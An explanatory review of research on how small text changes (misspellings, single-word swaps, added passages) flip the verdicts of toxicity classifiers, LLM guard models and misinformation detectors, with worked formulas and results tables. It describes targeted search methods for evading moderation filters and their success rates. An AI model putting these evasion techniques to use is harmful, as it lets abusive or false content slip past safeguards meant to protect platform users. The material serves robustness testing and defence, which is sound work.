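# How much text must be changed before a language model's judgement flips, and what this means for automated moderation

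## How a text is judged and how a change to it is measured

Automated moderation uses software to decide whether a comment or post may appear on a website, whether a chatbot should answer a request, and whether the chatbot's reply may be shown to the user. The software is usually a statistical model trained on texts that people have labelled.

Some of these decisions reverse when the text changes only slightly. If a writer misspells a word, rephrases a sentence or pastes a harmless paragraph in front, the software may leave up a comment it would have removed, or remove an innocent one. Researchers call the alteration a perturbation and the reversal a flip. A perturbation may be random, natural (the kind people make in ordinary writing) or targeted (found by searching for a change that flips the decision). How much a text must change before a flip occurs depends on the unit used to count the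 change and, even more, on how hard someone searches for a change that works.

### From text to decision

Before a language model processes a text, a program called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which are pieces from a fixed vocabulary. A common word often has its own token, while a rare or misspelled word tends to be split into several. The model turns the sequence of tokens into numbers, and how these lead to a decision depends on the type of system.

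A moderation classifier assigns a text to a category such as "hateful" or "allowed" by computing a score, usually between 0 and 1, and comparing it with a threshold. OpenAI offers developers such a classifier. According to OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026), it returns one overall yes-or-no flag, plus a flag and a score for each category of harm. OpenAI's developer guide advises customers to treat the scores as signals for their own policy, not as automatic blocking decisions. Because OpenAI keeps upgrading the model, a decision can flip even when the text is unchanged, and the guide warns that customers who set their own thresholds may have to reset them.

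The operator decides what happens to a comment that scores above the threshold. Coral Project's *Toxic Comments*, older documentation for a commenting tool, describes a default threshold of 0.8 on a toxicity score from Perspective, a Google classifier. If a comment scores higher, the tool warns the writer and offers a chance to revise it. If the revised comment still exceeds 0.8, the tool holds it back until a moderator reviews it.

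A guard model is a language model trained to label prompts sent to another model, or that model's answers, as safe or unsafe. *Llama Guard* (2023) presents an early example, which receives the list of forbidden categories as part of its input, together with the conversation. According to Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, a guard model usually receives either the user's request alone or the request with the chatbot's reply, and writes a word such as "safe" or "unsafe". If the word is "unsafe", it then names the category.

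The guard's score comes from the probabilities behind that word. Before a language model writes a token, it gives every token in its vocabulary a raw number, the logit. If u is the logit of "unsafe" and s that of "safe", the unsafe score is

e^u / (e^u + e^s),

which depends only on the difference between u and s. With a difference of 0.2 the score is 0.55, and with a difference of 4 it is 0.98. *Granite Guardian* (2024), which describes a guard model that answers "Yes" or "No", adds up the probabilities of all the leading tokens that contain either word, so that a capital letter or a stray space does not distort the result.

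Wang and Li (2025) describe their own guard product in *OpenGuardrails*. The product lets the operator choose the threshold, with presets of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. A text that scores 0.55 is unsafe at the two lower settings and safe at 0.7. Wang and Li object that a rival guard, Qwen3Guard, gives its verdict only as text, so the operator has no number to adjust. But a guard that always writes the more probable of two words in effect has a fixed threshold of 0.5.

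When a chatbot itself refuses a request, there is no separate label or visible threshold. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) describes a language model as a rule that assigns to each request a probability distribution over possible replies, from which the system draws one. A refusal is one of those replies, an apology with perhaps a sentence of explanation. To count refusals, a person or another model has to sort the replies, and may sort some of them wrongly. Because each reply is drawn at random, the same request may be refused one time and answered the next. Researchers can reduce this variation by setting the "temperature", which controls the randomness of the draw, to zero, so that the model takes the most probable token at each step. Even then, when an apologetic opening and a compliant one are almost equally probable, the small difference between them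 can decide the whole reply.

### Why texts near the threshold flip easily

At a threshold of 0.5, texts that score 0.52 and 0.95 get the same label. If an edit lowers both scores by 0.05, the first falls to 0.47 and its label flips, while the second falls to 0.90 and keeps its label. The margin is the distance from the score to the threshold, and the label flips when an edit moves the score toward the threshold by more than the margin.

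The number of decisions that flip across a collection therefore depends on how many texts score close to the threshold. If one text in five lies within 0.05 of the threshold, and an edit moves every score by 0.05, up or down with equal chance, then half of those texts cross it and about one text in ten flips. Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, derives the same relation for compressing a model to save memory while the text stays the same. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024), also on compression, uses the term "top margin" for the gap between the probabilities of a model's best and second-best answers. When this gap is very small, a small disturbance is enough to swap the two answers.

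The same change in the logits can change the score by different amounts. For example, an edit might reduce the difference between the "unsafe" and "safe" logits by 0.4. If the difference was 0.2, the score falls from 0.55 to 0.45 and the judgement flips. If it was 4, the score falls only from 0.98 to 0.97, because scores near the top of the scale change little when the logits change.

A flip from a very high or very low score deserves more concern than a flip from the middle. Pinneri and Louizos (2025) count the two separately in *Guarding the Meaning*. Their scores run from 0 for unsafe to 1 for safe, with a threshold of 0.5, and they treat originals between 0.25 and 0.75 as ambiguous. Small changes in score can be expected to cause flips in that band. They regard a flip from outside it as a more severe fault, because the model has not scored the reworded text consistently with the original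 even though the meaning stayed the same.

Moving the threshold also moves the range of scores in which a small change can flip the decision. The filter in *BanglaVeilGuard* (2026), which screens prompts written in Bangla, refuses a prompt when its unsafe score reaches 0.43. It sends any other prompt to review if the classifier's uncertainty (one minus the probability of its most likely label) reaches 0.45, and lets the rest through. It therefore refuses a prompt that scores 0.44 but not one that scores 0.42. An alternative setting lowers the threshold to 0.35 to catch more unsafe prompts. The filter then refuses both, and prompts that score around 0.35 become the unstable ones. The review option makes some flips less serious, because a prompt that falls below the refusal threshold may still go to review.

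Margins from different models are not on the same scale. A score of 0.8 means an 80% chance of being right only if the model is well calibrated, meaning that about 80 of every 100 decisions made with that confidence are correct. Liu and colleagues leave commercial moderation services out of their tests because those services' scores cannot simply be interpreted as probabilities. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) reports an extreme case in which guards that write out their reasoning before the verdict produce scores of almost exactly 0 or 1, leaving an operator hardly any room to place a threshold. Such wide margins are not good evidence of stability, because the reasoning has probably determined the verdict before the guard writes it, and a different wording of the text might have changed that reasoning.

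### Kinds of change and units of change

Four kinds of change recur in the experiments. The first replaces a word. *Evaluating LLM Robustness Under Domain-Specific Prompt Perturbations in Public Health Applications* (Zhao and Yang, 2026), for example, exchanges medical terms for everyday ones. The second is a misspelling, accidental or deliberate, that leaves the word recognisable to a reader but makes the tokenizer split it differently. The third rewords the sentence and may keep little of the original phrasing. The fourth adds text without changing the judged passage, as She and colleagues do by placing encyclopedia passages beside a request.

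A perturbation rate is the share of a text's units, such as words or characters, that somebody has changed. The sentence "you are all idiots" has 4 words and, with spaces, 18 characters. A typo in one letter of "all" changes 25% of the words and 5.6% of the characters. A percentage without its unit is therefore no use for comparing studies, since a rate of 5.6% in characters and a rate of 25% in words may describe the same edit.

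Counting tokens gives yet another figure. Suppose a tokenizer keeps each of the four original words whole but splits the misspelled one into two tokens. The change is then one substitution and one insertion, which makes two edits to a text of four tokens, or 50%.

Counting edits avoids some of this trouble. *AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) defines edit distance as the smallest number of deletions, insertions and substitutions that turn one sequence into another. It also allows the set of operations to be restricted, in which case the distance can depend on direction. If only deletions are allowed, "you are all idiots" can be turned into "you are idiots" in one step, but the reverse change is impossible. With all three operations allowed, the example sentence gives the following distances.

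| Change to "you are all idiots" | Original words changed | Edit distance in words | Edit distance in characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| One letter of "all" altered | 25% | 1 | 1 |
| "all" left out | 25% | 1 | 4 |
| "idiots" replaced by "fools" | 25% | 1 | 4 |
| "The match starts at noon on Saturday." put in front | 0% | 7 | 38 |

A percentage is a poor measure of the change in the last row, where all the original words remain but the text is more than twice as long. For added text, it makes more sense to report the amount added. In the other rows, the percentage depends on the length of the text. One word is 25% of this four-word sentence but 0.5% of a 200-word post, although the edit distance is 1 in both.

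Edit distance doesn't measure how much a change alters meaning. Inserting "not" after "are" is an edit of only one word, but the sentence no longer insults everyone. A thorough paraphrase may replace every word and leave the insult intact. Researchers therefore have to check separately whether a change is meaning-preserving, so that people would still give the text the same label.

### One change, several changes, or any change at all

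Two studies can use the same texts, allow the same changes and count them in the same unit, yet report very different fragility because they test the classifier for different things.

The mildest test, called the average case here, draws one change at random and records how often the decision flips. For a given text, the average case is p, the share of permitted changes that flip the decision. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) take a similar approach in *The Illusion of Robustness*. They put ten different passages of meaningless pseudo-words in front of each question, one at a time, and average the results. An experiment that applies one fixed change to each text, such as Zhao and Yang's, also counts as an average-case test, provided that nobody picked the change for its effect.

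A stricter test is whether at least one of k variants of the text flips the decision. If each variant independently flips it with probability p, the probability that at least one does is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Pinneri and Louizos measure this with a label flip rate, the share of original texts for which at least one paraphrase receives the other label. Such a rate means little unless k is known, because it tends to rise with each added paraphrase.

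The strictest test is the worst case, which is whether any change within a budget of, say, three edits flips the decision. Huang and colleagues count a classifier as robust at a text only if it gives the same answer to every text within the chosen edit distance.

The same classifier can have very different flip rates depending on how they are measured. Suppose that in a collection of 100 texts, 40 have no permitted change that flips the decision, while for each of the other 60, 3% of permitted changes flip it. The average-case flip rate is then 1.8%. If ten random variants of each text are tested, each of the 60 fragile texts has a 26.3% chance of at least one flip, so the expected flip rate for the collection is 15.8%. The worst-case rate, which counts every text that at least one permitted change can flip, is 60%.

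For the same texts and permitted changes, the average-case flip rate is never higher than the k-variant rate, which is never higher than the worst-case rate. One random change is the k-variant test with k equal to 1, and testing more variants can add flips but cannot undo any that have already occurred. Any flip among the k variants also proves that a flipping change exists, so that text counts towards the worst-case rate too. The order can reverse when the texts or permitted changes differ. For example, a worst-case rate for single misspellings may well be lower than an average-case rate for long passages of added text.

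Testing every possible change to a text is impractical. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, the four-word sentence has about 200,000 variants that differ in one word and about 15 billion that differ in two. Researchers therefore search for a change that flips the decision and report an attack success rate, the share of correctly classified texts for which the search found one. A failed search does not prove that no such change exists, so the attack success rate is a lower bound on the share of these texts that can be flipped. Unlike an ordinary flip rate, it excludes texts that the model misclassified before any change. To prove that a decision holds, researchers need a certified radius, a number of edits up to which no change can flip it. They often obtain one by classifying many randomly altered copies of the text (randomized smoothing).

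### Flip rate against accuracy

Developers usually report accuracy, the share of decisions that match the correct label, but it is a poor guide to stability. Suppose a classifier judges 100 texts and gets 80 right. After a small change to every text, 10 decisions go from right to wrong and 9 from wrong to right. Accuracy falls by only one point, to 79%, so the system looks to its operator about as good as before, even though 19 writers have received a different decision, a flip rate of 19%.

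The reason is that accuracy subtracts what the flip rate adds. With two labels and N texts,

- fall in accuracy = (right to wrong − wrong to right) / N
- flip rate = (right to wrong + wrong to right) / N

The flip rate is therefore at least as large as the change in accuracy, and it can be much larger. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026), on how far one can shrink a decision model before its answers change, gives the example of a model that changes 3% of its answers but keeps its accuracy because the newly correct answers offset the newly wrong ones.

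When a classifier has three or more labels, its decision can also change from one wrong label to another. Zhao and Yang count every changed label as a flip, but Dutta and colleagues exclude wrong-to-wrong changes, partly because users may care less about them. Two flip rates for such a classifier may therefore differ only because they use different definitions.

A flip rate can be measured without knowing the correct labels, because it only compares the decision before a change with the decision after. For the same reason, it does not distinguish flips that correct an error from flips that introduce one. Where correct labels exist, She and colleagues divide flips into negative ones, from right to wrong, and positive ones, from wrong to right. A low flip rate also does not show that a model judges well. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) observes that an item that keeps the same wrong answer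 does not flip. Similarly, a filter that allowed every text would have a flip rate of zero.

Some flips also occur with no change to the text. If a chatbot refuses a request nine times in ten, two identical attempts will disagree 18% of the time (2 × 0.9 × 0.1). An experimenter who asked once before an edit and once after it would attribute those disagreements to the edit. Zhang and colleagues correct for this by asking each question 20 times without any added text. They use only those answers to build mock experiments in which nothing has changed, then subtract the instability in the mock experiments from the instability in the real one. Software that makes no random choices may need a similar check, and *Sirius-Tiamat* reruns the unaltered model with its inputs in different orders and batch sizes to see how many decisions change.

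## Changing one word in classifiers of hate speech, news and reviews

Researchers measured how many words must change to flip a toxicity decision years before platforms used large language models for moderation. *TEXTBUGGER* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2018) ran a targeted search for such changes on Wikipedia comments averaging 55 words. Against a logistic regression, one of the simplest statistical classifiers, the search succeeded 92.3% of the time and changed 10.3% of the words, or about six in an average comment. Against ParallelDots, a commercial service, it succeeded 82.1% of the time and changed 4.0% of the words, or two to three. Google's Perspective classified 98.7% of the original comments correctly, but the search still succeeded 60.1% of the time against it and changed 5.6% of the words.

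The amount of text changed explains very little of an attack's success. When Li and colleagues altered 10% of the words at random, they succeeded only 0.5% to 1.4% of the time against the three classifiers they had trained themselves. The targeted search changed about the same share of words, 9.5% to 10.8%, and succeeded 82.5% to 94.8% of the time. *Multiclass Hate Speech Detection with RoBERTa-OTA* (2026) also found that untargeted changes to tweets had little effect. Inserting abbreviations at a rate of 30% lowered the F1 score of two classifiers by only 0.17 and 0.65 points. F1 combines the share of a category's items that a classifier finds with the share of its labels for that category that are right. Like accuracy, it can hide flips that offset each other, so the flip rate may be higher than these small falls suggest.

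Most of the changes in *TEXTBUGGER* were misspellings, and whole-word replacements were the least common kind of change. Li and colleagues asked 297 people to label 500 original and 500 altered texts, and they gave the expected label to 95.5% of the originals and 94.9% of the altered texts. But these figures combine film reviews with toxic comments, so they do not show how well the meaning survived in the toxic comments alone.

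The search in *TEXTBUGGER* also relied on the classifier's scores, which a person posting on a platform does not normally see. *Cyberbullying Classifiers are Sensitive to Model-Agnostic Perturbations* (2022) describes an experiment that did not use scores from the classifier under test. A separate classifier, trained on other data, identified the words that most affected its own decision, and language models supplied replacements. The experimenters replaced one to three words per message on average, and kept the replacements whether or not they flipped the judgement of the classifier under test.

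The main classifier tested was a version of BERT, a small language model that Google released in 2018. It detected 53.7% of the original bullying messages, but only 36.2% to 44.4% after the replacements, depending on which language model supplied the words. Some of the messages it stopped detecting may no longer have been bullying, because the language models occasionally replaced a word with its opposite. In one message, for example, "hate" replaced "like".

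### Measuring what each word can do

Xu, Alnegheimish and colleagues (2024), most of them at MIT, noticed that earlier searches were free to change several words to flip a classifier's judgement, but many of the successful changes involved only one. Single-word changes made up from 17% of the successes for one search on news stories to 67% for another on film reviews. In *Single Word Change is All You Need*, they therefore measured how well each word in a classifier's vocabulary could flip a judgement by itself.

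The test takes a text x that the classifier labels correctly and a word w. It replaces the first word of x with w and runs the classifier, then restores the first word and replaces the second, and so on to the end. If the classifier mislabels at least one of these versions, w can flip x, and A(x, w) equals 1. Otherwise A(x, w) equals 0.

With n correctly classified texts and m words in the vocabulary, the flip capability of a word is the share of texts that it can flip:

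κ(w) = (1/n) Σₓ A(x, w)

The robustness of the classifier is the share of all text-word pairs in which the word cannot flip the text from any position:

ρ = (1/nm) Σₓ Σ_w [1 − A(x, w)]

There are nm pairs, so the 1s in the second formula add up to nm and contribute exactly 1 to ρ. What remains to subtract is the sum of A(x, w) over all pairs, divided by nm. For each word, the sum over texts divided by n is κ(w), which leaves

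ρ = 1 − (1/m) Σ_w κ(w)

ρ is 1 minus the average κ. The invented example below has three correctly classified news sentences and a vocabulary of four words. "Flip" means the word changes the label when placed in at least one position.

| Sentence and correct label | "online" | "software" | "goal" | "river" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Shares fell after the report" (business) | flip | flip | no flip | no flip |
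| "The bank cut its forecast" (business) | flip | no flip | no flip | no flip |
| "The striker scored twice" (sport) | no flip | no flip | no flip | no flip |
| κ of the word | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 0 |

The average κ is (2/3 + 1/3 + 0 + 0)/4 = 1/4, so ρ is 3/4. Counting the cells gives the same result, since 9 of the 12 pairs contain no flip.

The single word "online" flips two of the three sentences, even though ρ is 75%. A perfect search would have an attack success rate of 67%, because it needs only one word that works for each sentence it flips. ρ depends on how many words work, so it distinguishes a sentence that only one word can flip from a sentence that thousands can.

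### Results for single words

Xu and colleagues tried every word in every position on two BERT classifiers, one for news topics and one for film reviews. This took 197 hours for news and 115 for reviews on one graphics processor. Of the words in the vocabulary, 95% could each flip the classification of at least 6.5% of the news stories and 12.4% of the reviews. The average word could flip 9.1% of the stories and 16.2% of the reviews, giving a ρ of 90.9% for news and 83.8% for reviews.

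The chance that a random replacement flips a decision may be much lower than these averages, because a word counts as able to flip a text even if it works from only one position. The news stories average 43 words, so if each successful word worked from a single position, a random word in a random position would flip a story about 0.2% of the time. The true figure must be between that and 9.1%, so the results are compatible with the very low rates for random changes in *TEXTBUGGER*.

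Nearly every word can flip some decisions when it replaces another, probably because the word taken out often matters more than the word put in. If a story's label depends on one term, replacing that term with almost any other word can flip the decision.

According to Xu and colleagues, the most powerful 0.1% of the vocabulary, some 20 to 30 words, can flip as much as 38.7% of the news stories and 49.4% of the reviews. Their appendix gives a κ of 49% for "Linux" on news, so 38.7% is probably the minimum for these words, not the maximum. Replacing one word with "Linux" does not turn a sports report into technology news, so Xu and colleagues conclude that the classifier has probably learned a superficial link between the word and the category. On film reviews, however, most of the ten most powerful words are negative words such as "never", which can change what the reviewer is saying.

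Xu and colleagues found that 0.1% of the words can flip almost half of the texts. MIT's *A new way to test how well AI systems classify text* (2025), an article for the public about this research, says instead that these words could account for "almost half of all these reversals" in some applications. Even if each of these words could flip every film review, they would account for only about 0.6% of all the text-word pairs that flip, because the other 99.9% of the vocabulary can flip reviews too. The article also says that most successful changes involved a single word. That is true of two of the three earlier searches on film reviews but none of the three on news.

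The hate speech collection is the most relevant to moderation. Its texts average 23 words, so one word is about 4% of a text of average length. The table gives the results for BERT.

| Texts | Average length in words | Accuracy | ρ (estimate) | Attack success rate with one word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topics | 43 | 93.7% | 91.5% | 82.7% |
| Film reviews | 32 | 87.7% | 86.4% | 93.5% |
| Film reviews, shorter collection | 20 | 80.6% | 74.7% | 82.1% |
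| Hate speech | 23 | 94.5% | 72.6% | 92.1% |

The values of ρ in the table are upper bounds because Xu and colleagues missed some flips. To save time, they tested only the replacements most likely to succeed and assumed that the rest would fail. For news, the estimate of 91.5% is close to the exact value of 90.9%. The gap is larger for film reviews, where the estimate is 86.4% and the exact value is 83.8%.

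BERT had its highest accuracy on hate speech but also its lowest ρ. An operator who looked only at accuracy would have judged the hate speech classifier the most dependable of the four. Two related models also had their lowest ρ on hate speech, despite high accuracy. DistilBERT, a compressed version of BERT, had a ρ of 73.8%, an accuracy of 93.3% and an attack success rate of 94.2%. For RoBERTa, which has a similar design but different training, the figures were 73.1%, 94.3% and 86.1%.

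How fragile a classifier appears also depends on the search method. Three earlier methods flipped 31.1%, 33.9% and 49.0% of BERT's correct decisions on hate speech, counting only one-word changes, while the new search flipped 92.1%. All four figures are lower bounds for the same classifier, so someone who used only the weakest method would have missed at least two-thirds of the decisions that one word can flip. But the new search starts from estimates of κ, which require access to the classifier's internal calculations. An ordinary user who rewrites a rejected post once or twice is much less likely to succeed.

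### Whether the new label is wrong

A flip is a fault only if the old label still fits the changed text, but κ and ρ count every flip, regardless of what the new text means. If a sentence is hateful only because of one slur, replacing the slur with "table" makes the sentence harmless, and a classifier should then allow it. The label should also change when a slur replaces a word in a friendly sentence. Hatefulness may depend on a single word much more often than the topic of a news story does, so part of the low ρ for hate speech may reflect correct decisions.

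The attack success rate is stricter because Xu and colleagues count a success only if the altered text has a similarity above 0.8 to the original. To calculate similarity, they use a model called the Universal Sentence Encoder to turn each sentence into a list of numbers, then compare the two lists. The similarity is 1 if the lists, treated as vectors, point in the same direction.

This requirement removes some of the meaningless flips, but probably not all. When one word in 23 changes, the other 22 can keep the similarity high even if the changed word was the hateful one. The cyberbullying study found this weakness in another automatic measure. In the message where language models were used to replace "like", the version with "want" scored 0.809 and the version with "hate" 0.807.

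Human judgement is a better test. Xu and colleagues took 100 altered news stories and 100 altered reviews, and asked two people per text whether it still belonged to its original category. They said yes in 87% of the judgements on news and 93% of those on reviews. If these samples are representative, changing one word can flip the classifier's label for about 72% of the news stories and 87% of the reviews without changing the category readers would choose. The judgements are somewhat noisy, since the two people agreed on only 83% of the news stories and 79% of the reviews.

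Neither the main text nor the appendix gives such a check for hate speech, so the 92.1% depends only on the similarity score. Research on misinformation detectors has the same difficulty. Even if readers found that half of the successful changes had altered the correct label, the success rate would still be about 46%, which is a serious problem.

### Retraining against one-word changes

Xu and colleagues also trained the classifiers further on sentences with one word replaced, keeping the original labels, and then ran their search again. For BERT on hate speech, the success rate fell from 92.1% to 64.4%, while accuracy on unaltered texts fell only from 94.5% to 93.7%. On news, the success rate fell from 82.7% to 33.7%, and accuracy rose slightly. MIT's article compares this 33.7% with a rate of 66% for "competing methods of testing". In the paper, however, 66.2% is the rate for BERT after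 retraining on random replacements, so the figures compare two ways of training.

The benefit varied. The success rate rose only from 73.2% to 73.4% for DistilBERT on film reviews, but from 68.1% to 70.8% for RoBERTa on the shorter reviews.

On hate speech, retraining greatly reduced the number of words that could flip BERT's decisions, but the search still found one for almost two texts in three. ρ on the test texts rose from 71.4% to 92.5%. Xu and colleagues leave out punctuation and word fragments, which reduces the vocabulary to about 20,000 words. On average, about 5,700 of these words could flip a text before retraining and about 1,500 could afterwards. Proving that the decisions the search failed to flip are safe would take a mathematical guarantee.

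This kind of retraining carries a risk for moderation that the accuracy figures may not reveal. One step inserts a word that is much more common in another category into a text without changing the text's label. In news, this teaches the classifier that a sports story containing a technology word is still about sport. In hate speech, it can mean inserting a word typical of hateful posts into a harmless sentence and training the classifier to call the result harmless. That label is sometimes right, but if the word is a slur, the classifier may learn to overlook it.

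Retraining had a clearer drawback in the cyberbullying study. Retraining the classifier on messages with word replacements from BERT raised the share of altered bullying messages it detected by about 16 percentage points on average, but lowered its F1 score on ordinary messages from 0.563 to 0.538.

### Newer tests and larger models

BERT, DistilBERT and RoBERTa are old and very small by the standards of 2026. Trying every word in every position took 197 hours for a BERT classifier and would take far more computing time for a model hundreds of times larger. Most newer tests use searches that may change several words, so they do not directly show the effect of changing just one.

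*Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026) repeats an earlier set of experiments on hate speech detectors with new texts. In two tests on three detectors, a search that replaced words succeeded 77% to 93% of the time and changed 14% to 19% of the words. These success rates were all lower than in the original experiments, by 2 to 12 percentage points. The detectors are still easy to flip, but the search changed a much larger share of the words than in Xu and colleagues' hate speech texts, where changing one word changes 4% of the text.

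*Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation* (2025) tested four small toxicity classifiers based on BERT and RoBERTa. Their accuracy was 78% to 86% on ordinary texts, but fell to between 0.06% and 0.21% under attack by a token-replacing search with full access to the model. To find the parts of each model that mattered most, the experimenters switched off its 144 attention heads (components that relate the words of a text to one another) one at a time. In one RoBERTa classifier, switching off a single head lowered accuracy by almost 12 points. No single head mattered that much in the two classifiers trained on subtler, machine-written hate speech, yet the attack defeated them just as completely, so dependence on one component cannot be the whole explanation.

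*Evaluating LLMs Robustness in Less Resourced Languages with Proxy Models* (2025) reports much lower success rates, from 1% to 28%, on small classifiers of Polish text. As in the English experiments, changing influential words worked significantly better than changing words chosen at random. The low rates may mean that these classifiers are more robust, or only that the search was weaker.

Large language models can also classify text by writing a verdict in words, as guard models do. *From Insight to Exploit* (2025) describes a set-up in which the model needs no training on labelled examples for the task. It therefore has less opportunity to learn false links from such examples, like the one between "Linux" and technology news, although it may have learned others from its general training.

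The models tested in *PivotAttack* (2026) include large ones such as Qwen and Gemma. Its search uses only the model's label, not its score. On one model, it flipped the label on 51.5% of film reviews after changing 6.0% of the tokens, which would be about two words in a 32-word review. On Yelp reviews it succeeded only 12.9% of the time, with 1.6% of the tokens changed. *PivotAttack* left out texts on which Qwen or Gemma refused to answer. A moderation system would need a rule for such refusals, since the operator would have no label to act on.

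Changing the operator's instructions can also flip a large model's judgement. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) reports a case in which Claude Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, judged a record of an AI agent's actions. The agent had tried to collect prices from a competitor's website without checking the terms of service. The model called this unsafe when the policy said "must not", but safe when the policy said "is prohibited from". The study suggests that the model had memorised certain policy phrases and their usual verdicts, but one example is not enough to establish this.

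## Misinformation detectors and the test of unchanged meaning

A misinformation detector should change its label in response to some very small edits, because altering one digit can make a true claim false. Tests of how easily the label flips therefore also need to measure how much of the text's meaning survives. *Verifying the robustness of automatic credibility assessment* (Przybyła, Shvets and Saggion, 2024) does this with BODEGA, a benchmark that simulates a platform's filter and a writer trying to get texts past it.

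### Four tasks and one score

BODEGA has four tasks, each with about 400 test texts and two labels, credible and non-credible. In the fact-checking task, the classifier predicts whether sentences from Wikipedia support or refute a claim. In the news task, it predicts from an article whether the publisher is hyperpartisan, meaning strongly biased towards one political side. In the propaganda task, it predicts whether a single sentence uses a technique such as flag-waving. In the rumour task, it predicts from a Twitter thread whether the first post spreads information without a reliable source.

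Text labelled "non-credible" can still be true. An article gets the label because of its publisher, whatever its content, and a rumour may later prove correct.

Przybyła and colleagues then use eight search methods to try to flip the decisions. Most of the methods use the classifier's scores, and none has a limit on the number of attempts. The researchers acknowledge that real platforms reveal almost nothing about their filters, so these conditions favour the search.

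Each altered text receives a score between 0 and 1:

BODEGA score = flip × meaning similarity × character similarity

The flip value is 1 if the decision changed and 0 if it did not. Meaning similarity comes from BLEURT, a model trained to rate how closely two sentences agree in meaning. For texts of several sentences, BODEGA averages the ratings over pairs of matching sentences. Character similarity is 1 − d/L, where d is the edit distance in characters and L is the length of the longer text.

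Suppose a search flips the decision on a 120-character sentence by changing 6 characters, and BLEURT rates the two versions at 0.80. Character similarity is 1 − 6/120 = 0.95, so the score is 1 × 0.80 × 0.95 = 0.76. If the decision had stayed the same, the score would be 0 however similar the texts were. If the search also scores 0.60 on a second text and fails on two more, its average score is (0.76 + 0.60 + 0 + 0)/4 = 0.34.

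The same average score can come from flipping many decisions with changes that preserve meaning poorly, or fewer decisions with changes that preserve it well. On news articles, a search that alters single characters averaged 0.25, flipping a third of the decisions with a meaning similarity of 0.78. On rumours, a search that replaces words also averaged 0.25, but it flipped 62% of the decisions with a meaning similarity of 0.42.

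### Results by task

The table shows results averaged over four classifiers for BERT-ATTACK, the word-replacing search that did best on most tasks. Some of the flips corrected a wrong label, so the figures are not attack success rates.

| Task | Text judged | Decisions flipped | Meaning similarity | Character similarity | Attempts per text | BODEGA score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | article | 90% | 0.63 | 0.97 | 910 | 0.56 |
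| Fact checking | claim and evidence | 83% | 0.72 | 0.95 | 153 | 0.57 |
| Propaganda | sentence | 72% | 0.69 | 0.91 | 76 | 0.46 |
| Rumours | Twitter thread | 62% | 0.42 | 0.94 | 860 | 0.25 |

Articles offer many places to make a change, and the search flipped the classifier's judgement on nine in ten of them while leaving about 97% of the characters unchanged. But it needed about 900 attempts per article, probably far more than a platform would tolerate from one account. Judgements on rumour threads were the hardest to flip, perhaps because each reply gives the classifier more evidence. The threads' low score is less reliable than the others, since Przybyła and colleagues doubt that BLEURT works well on the irregular language of tweets.

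One of the eight methods paraphrases the whole text. It flipped the detector's judgement on 82% of the news articles, the second-highest rate, after only about 12 attempts per article. But its meaning similarity was 0.09 and its BODEGA score 0.00, so the paraphrases kept almost nothing of the original articles.

### Whether larger models are harder to flip

The four classifiers are a small neural network called BiLSTM, BERT, and two versions of Google's Gemma with 2 and 7 billion parameters. According to the paper's abstract, attacks on Gemma were up to 27% more successful than attacks on BERT. This figure comes from fact checking, the task with the widest gap, where the BODEGA score was 0.52 for the larger Gemma and 0.41 for BERT (0.52/0.41 is 1.27). Each is the score of the best search against that model, starting from false claims the model had correctly rejected. The 27% is therefore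 a relative difference in a combined score, and we can't tell from it exactly how many more decisions flipped.

The next table gives the best score against each model. The first number in each cell counts only non-credible texts that the classifier caught at first but missed after the search altered them. The second counts any flip on any text.

| Task | BiLSTM | BERT | Gemma 2B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
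| Fact checking | 0.59 / 0.61 | 0.41 / 0.53 | 0.50 / 0.57 | 0.52 / 0.58 |
| News | 0.61 / 0.64 | 0.57 / 0.60 | 0.57 / 0.55 | 0.31 / 0.45 |
| Propaganda | 0.66 / 0.54 | 0.50 / 0.50 | 0.55 / 0.50 | 0.53 / 0.44 |
| Rumours | 0.62 / 0.32 | 0.39 / 0.20 | 0.41 / 0.30 | 0.44 / 0.21 |

On the first count, the larger Gemma was more vulnerable than BERT in three tasks and much less vulnerable on news. On the second, it was less vulnerable on news and propaganda, and the two models were almost equally vulnerable on rumours. The first count is closer to what platforms worry about, but the gaps on propaganda and rumours are small and probably based on fewer than 150 texts each, because only about a third of the texts in those collections are non-credible.

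The number of attempts doesn't rank the models consistently either. For caught news articles, the best search needed 565 attempts against BiLSTM, 754 against BERT and 2,313 against the larger Gemma. For false claims, it needed 207 against BERT and 174 against the larger Gemma.

The models differed in training as well as size. Przybyła and colleagues trained BERT in full, but to save computing power they adjusted only a small set of added parameters in Gemma, at reduced numerical precision. The results therefore suggest only that a larger and more accurate model is not necessarily more stable. In fact checking, the larger Gemma had a better F1 score than BERT (0.97 against 0.94), but its judgements were still easier to flip.

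All four models predate 2025, and none of them reasons in writing before it answers. *PivotAttack* tested larger models, but its success rates varied too much with the texts to isolate the effect of size. Testing whether reasoning helps is also difficult, because most of BODEGA's searches rely on small changes in the score, and guards that reason in writing often give scores too extreme to show them. Such a search might fail even if a reworded text would flip the verdict.

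### What similarity scores miss

As with single-word changes, a flip may be correct because the meaning has changed. Other changes garble the text so much that a reader would notice. This is a serious objection to the whole line of research, since counting either kind of change as a success may inflate the measured fragility.

Przybyła and colleagues checked this by hand on 80 altered texts, the 20 with the highest BODEGA scores in each task. In 14 of them, the meaning had changed so much that the old label might no longer apply. Eight of these were rumours, five were fact-checking texts and one was a news article. In one fact-checking example, the search changed a film's year from 1986 to 1987, which made a true claim false, so the classifier was right to change its label.

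These were the best changes in the benchmark, made against BiLSTM, the weakest classifier. The share of spoiled texts is probably higher among ordinary successful changes.

A label can still be correct after a sentence's meaning changes. In a propaganda sentence that began "Despite the hysteria of the left", the search replaced "Despite" with "Given". BiLSTM's prediction changed from propaganda, with 95% confidence, to not propaganda, with 55% confidence. The new word reverses the logic of the sentence, but the loaded phrase remains, so the sentence is presumably still propaganda. Moderation depends on whether the label still fits, which a general similarity score does not measure directly.

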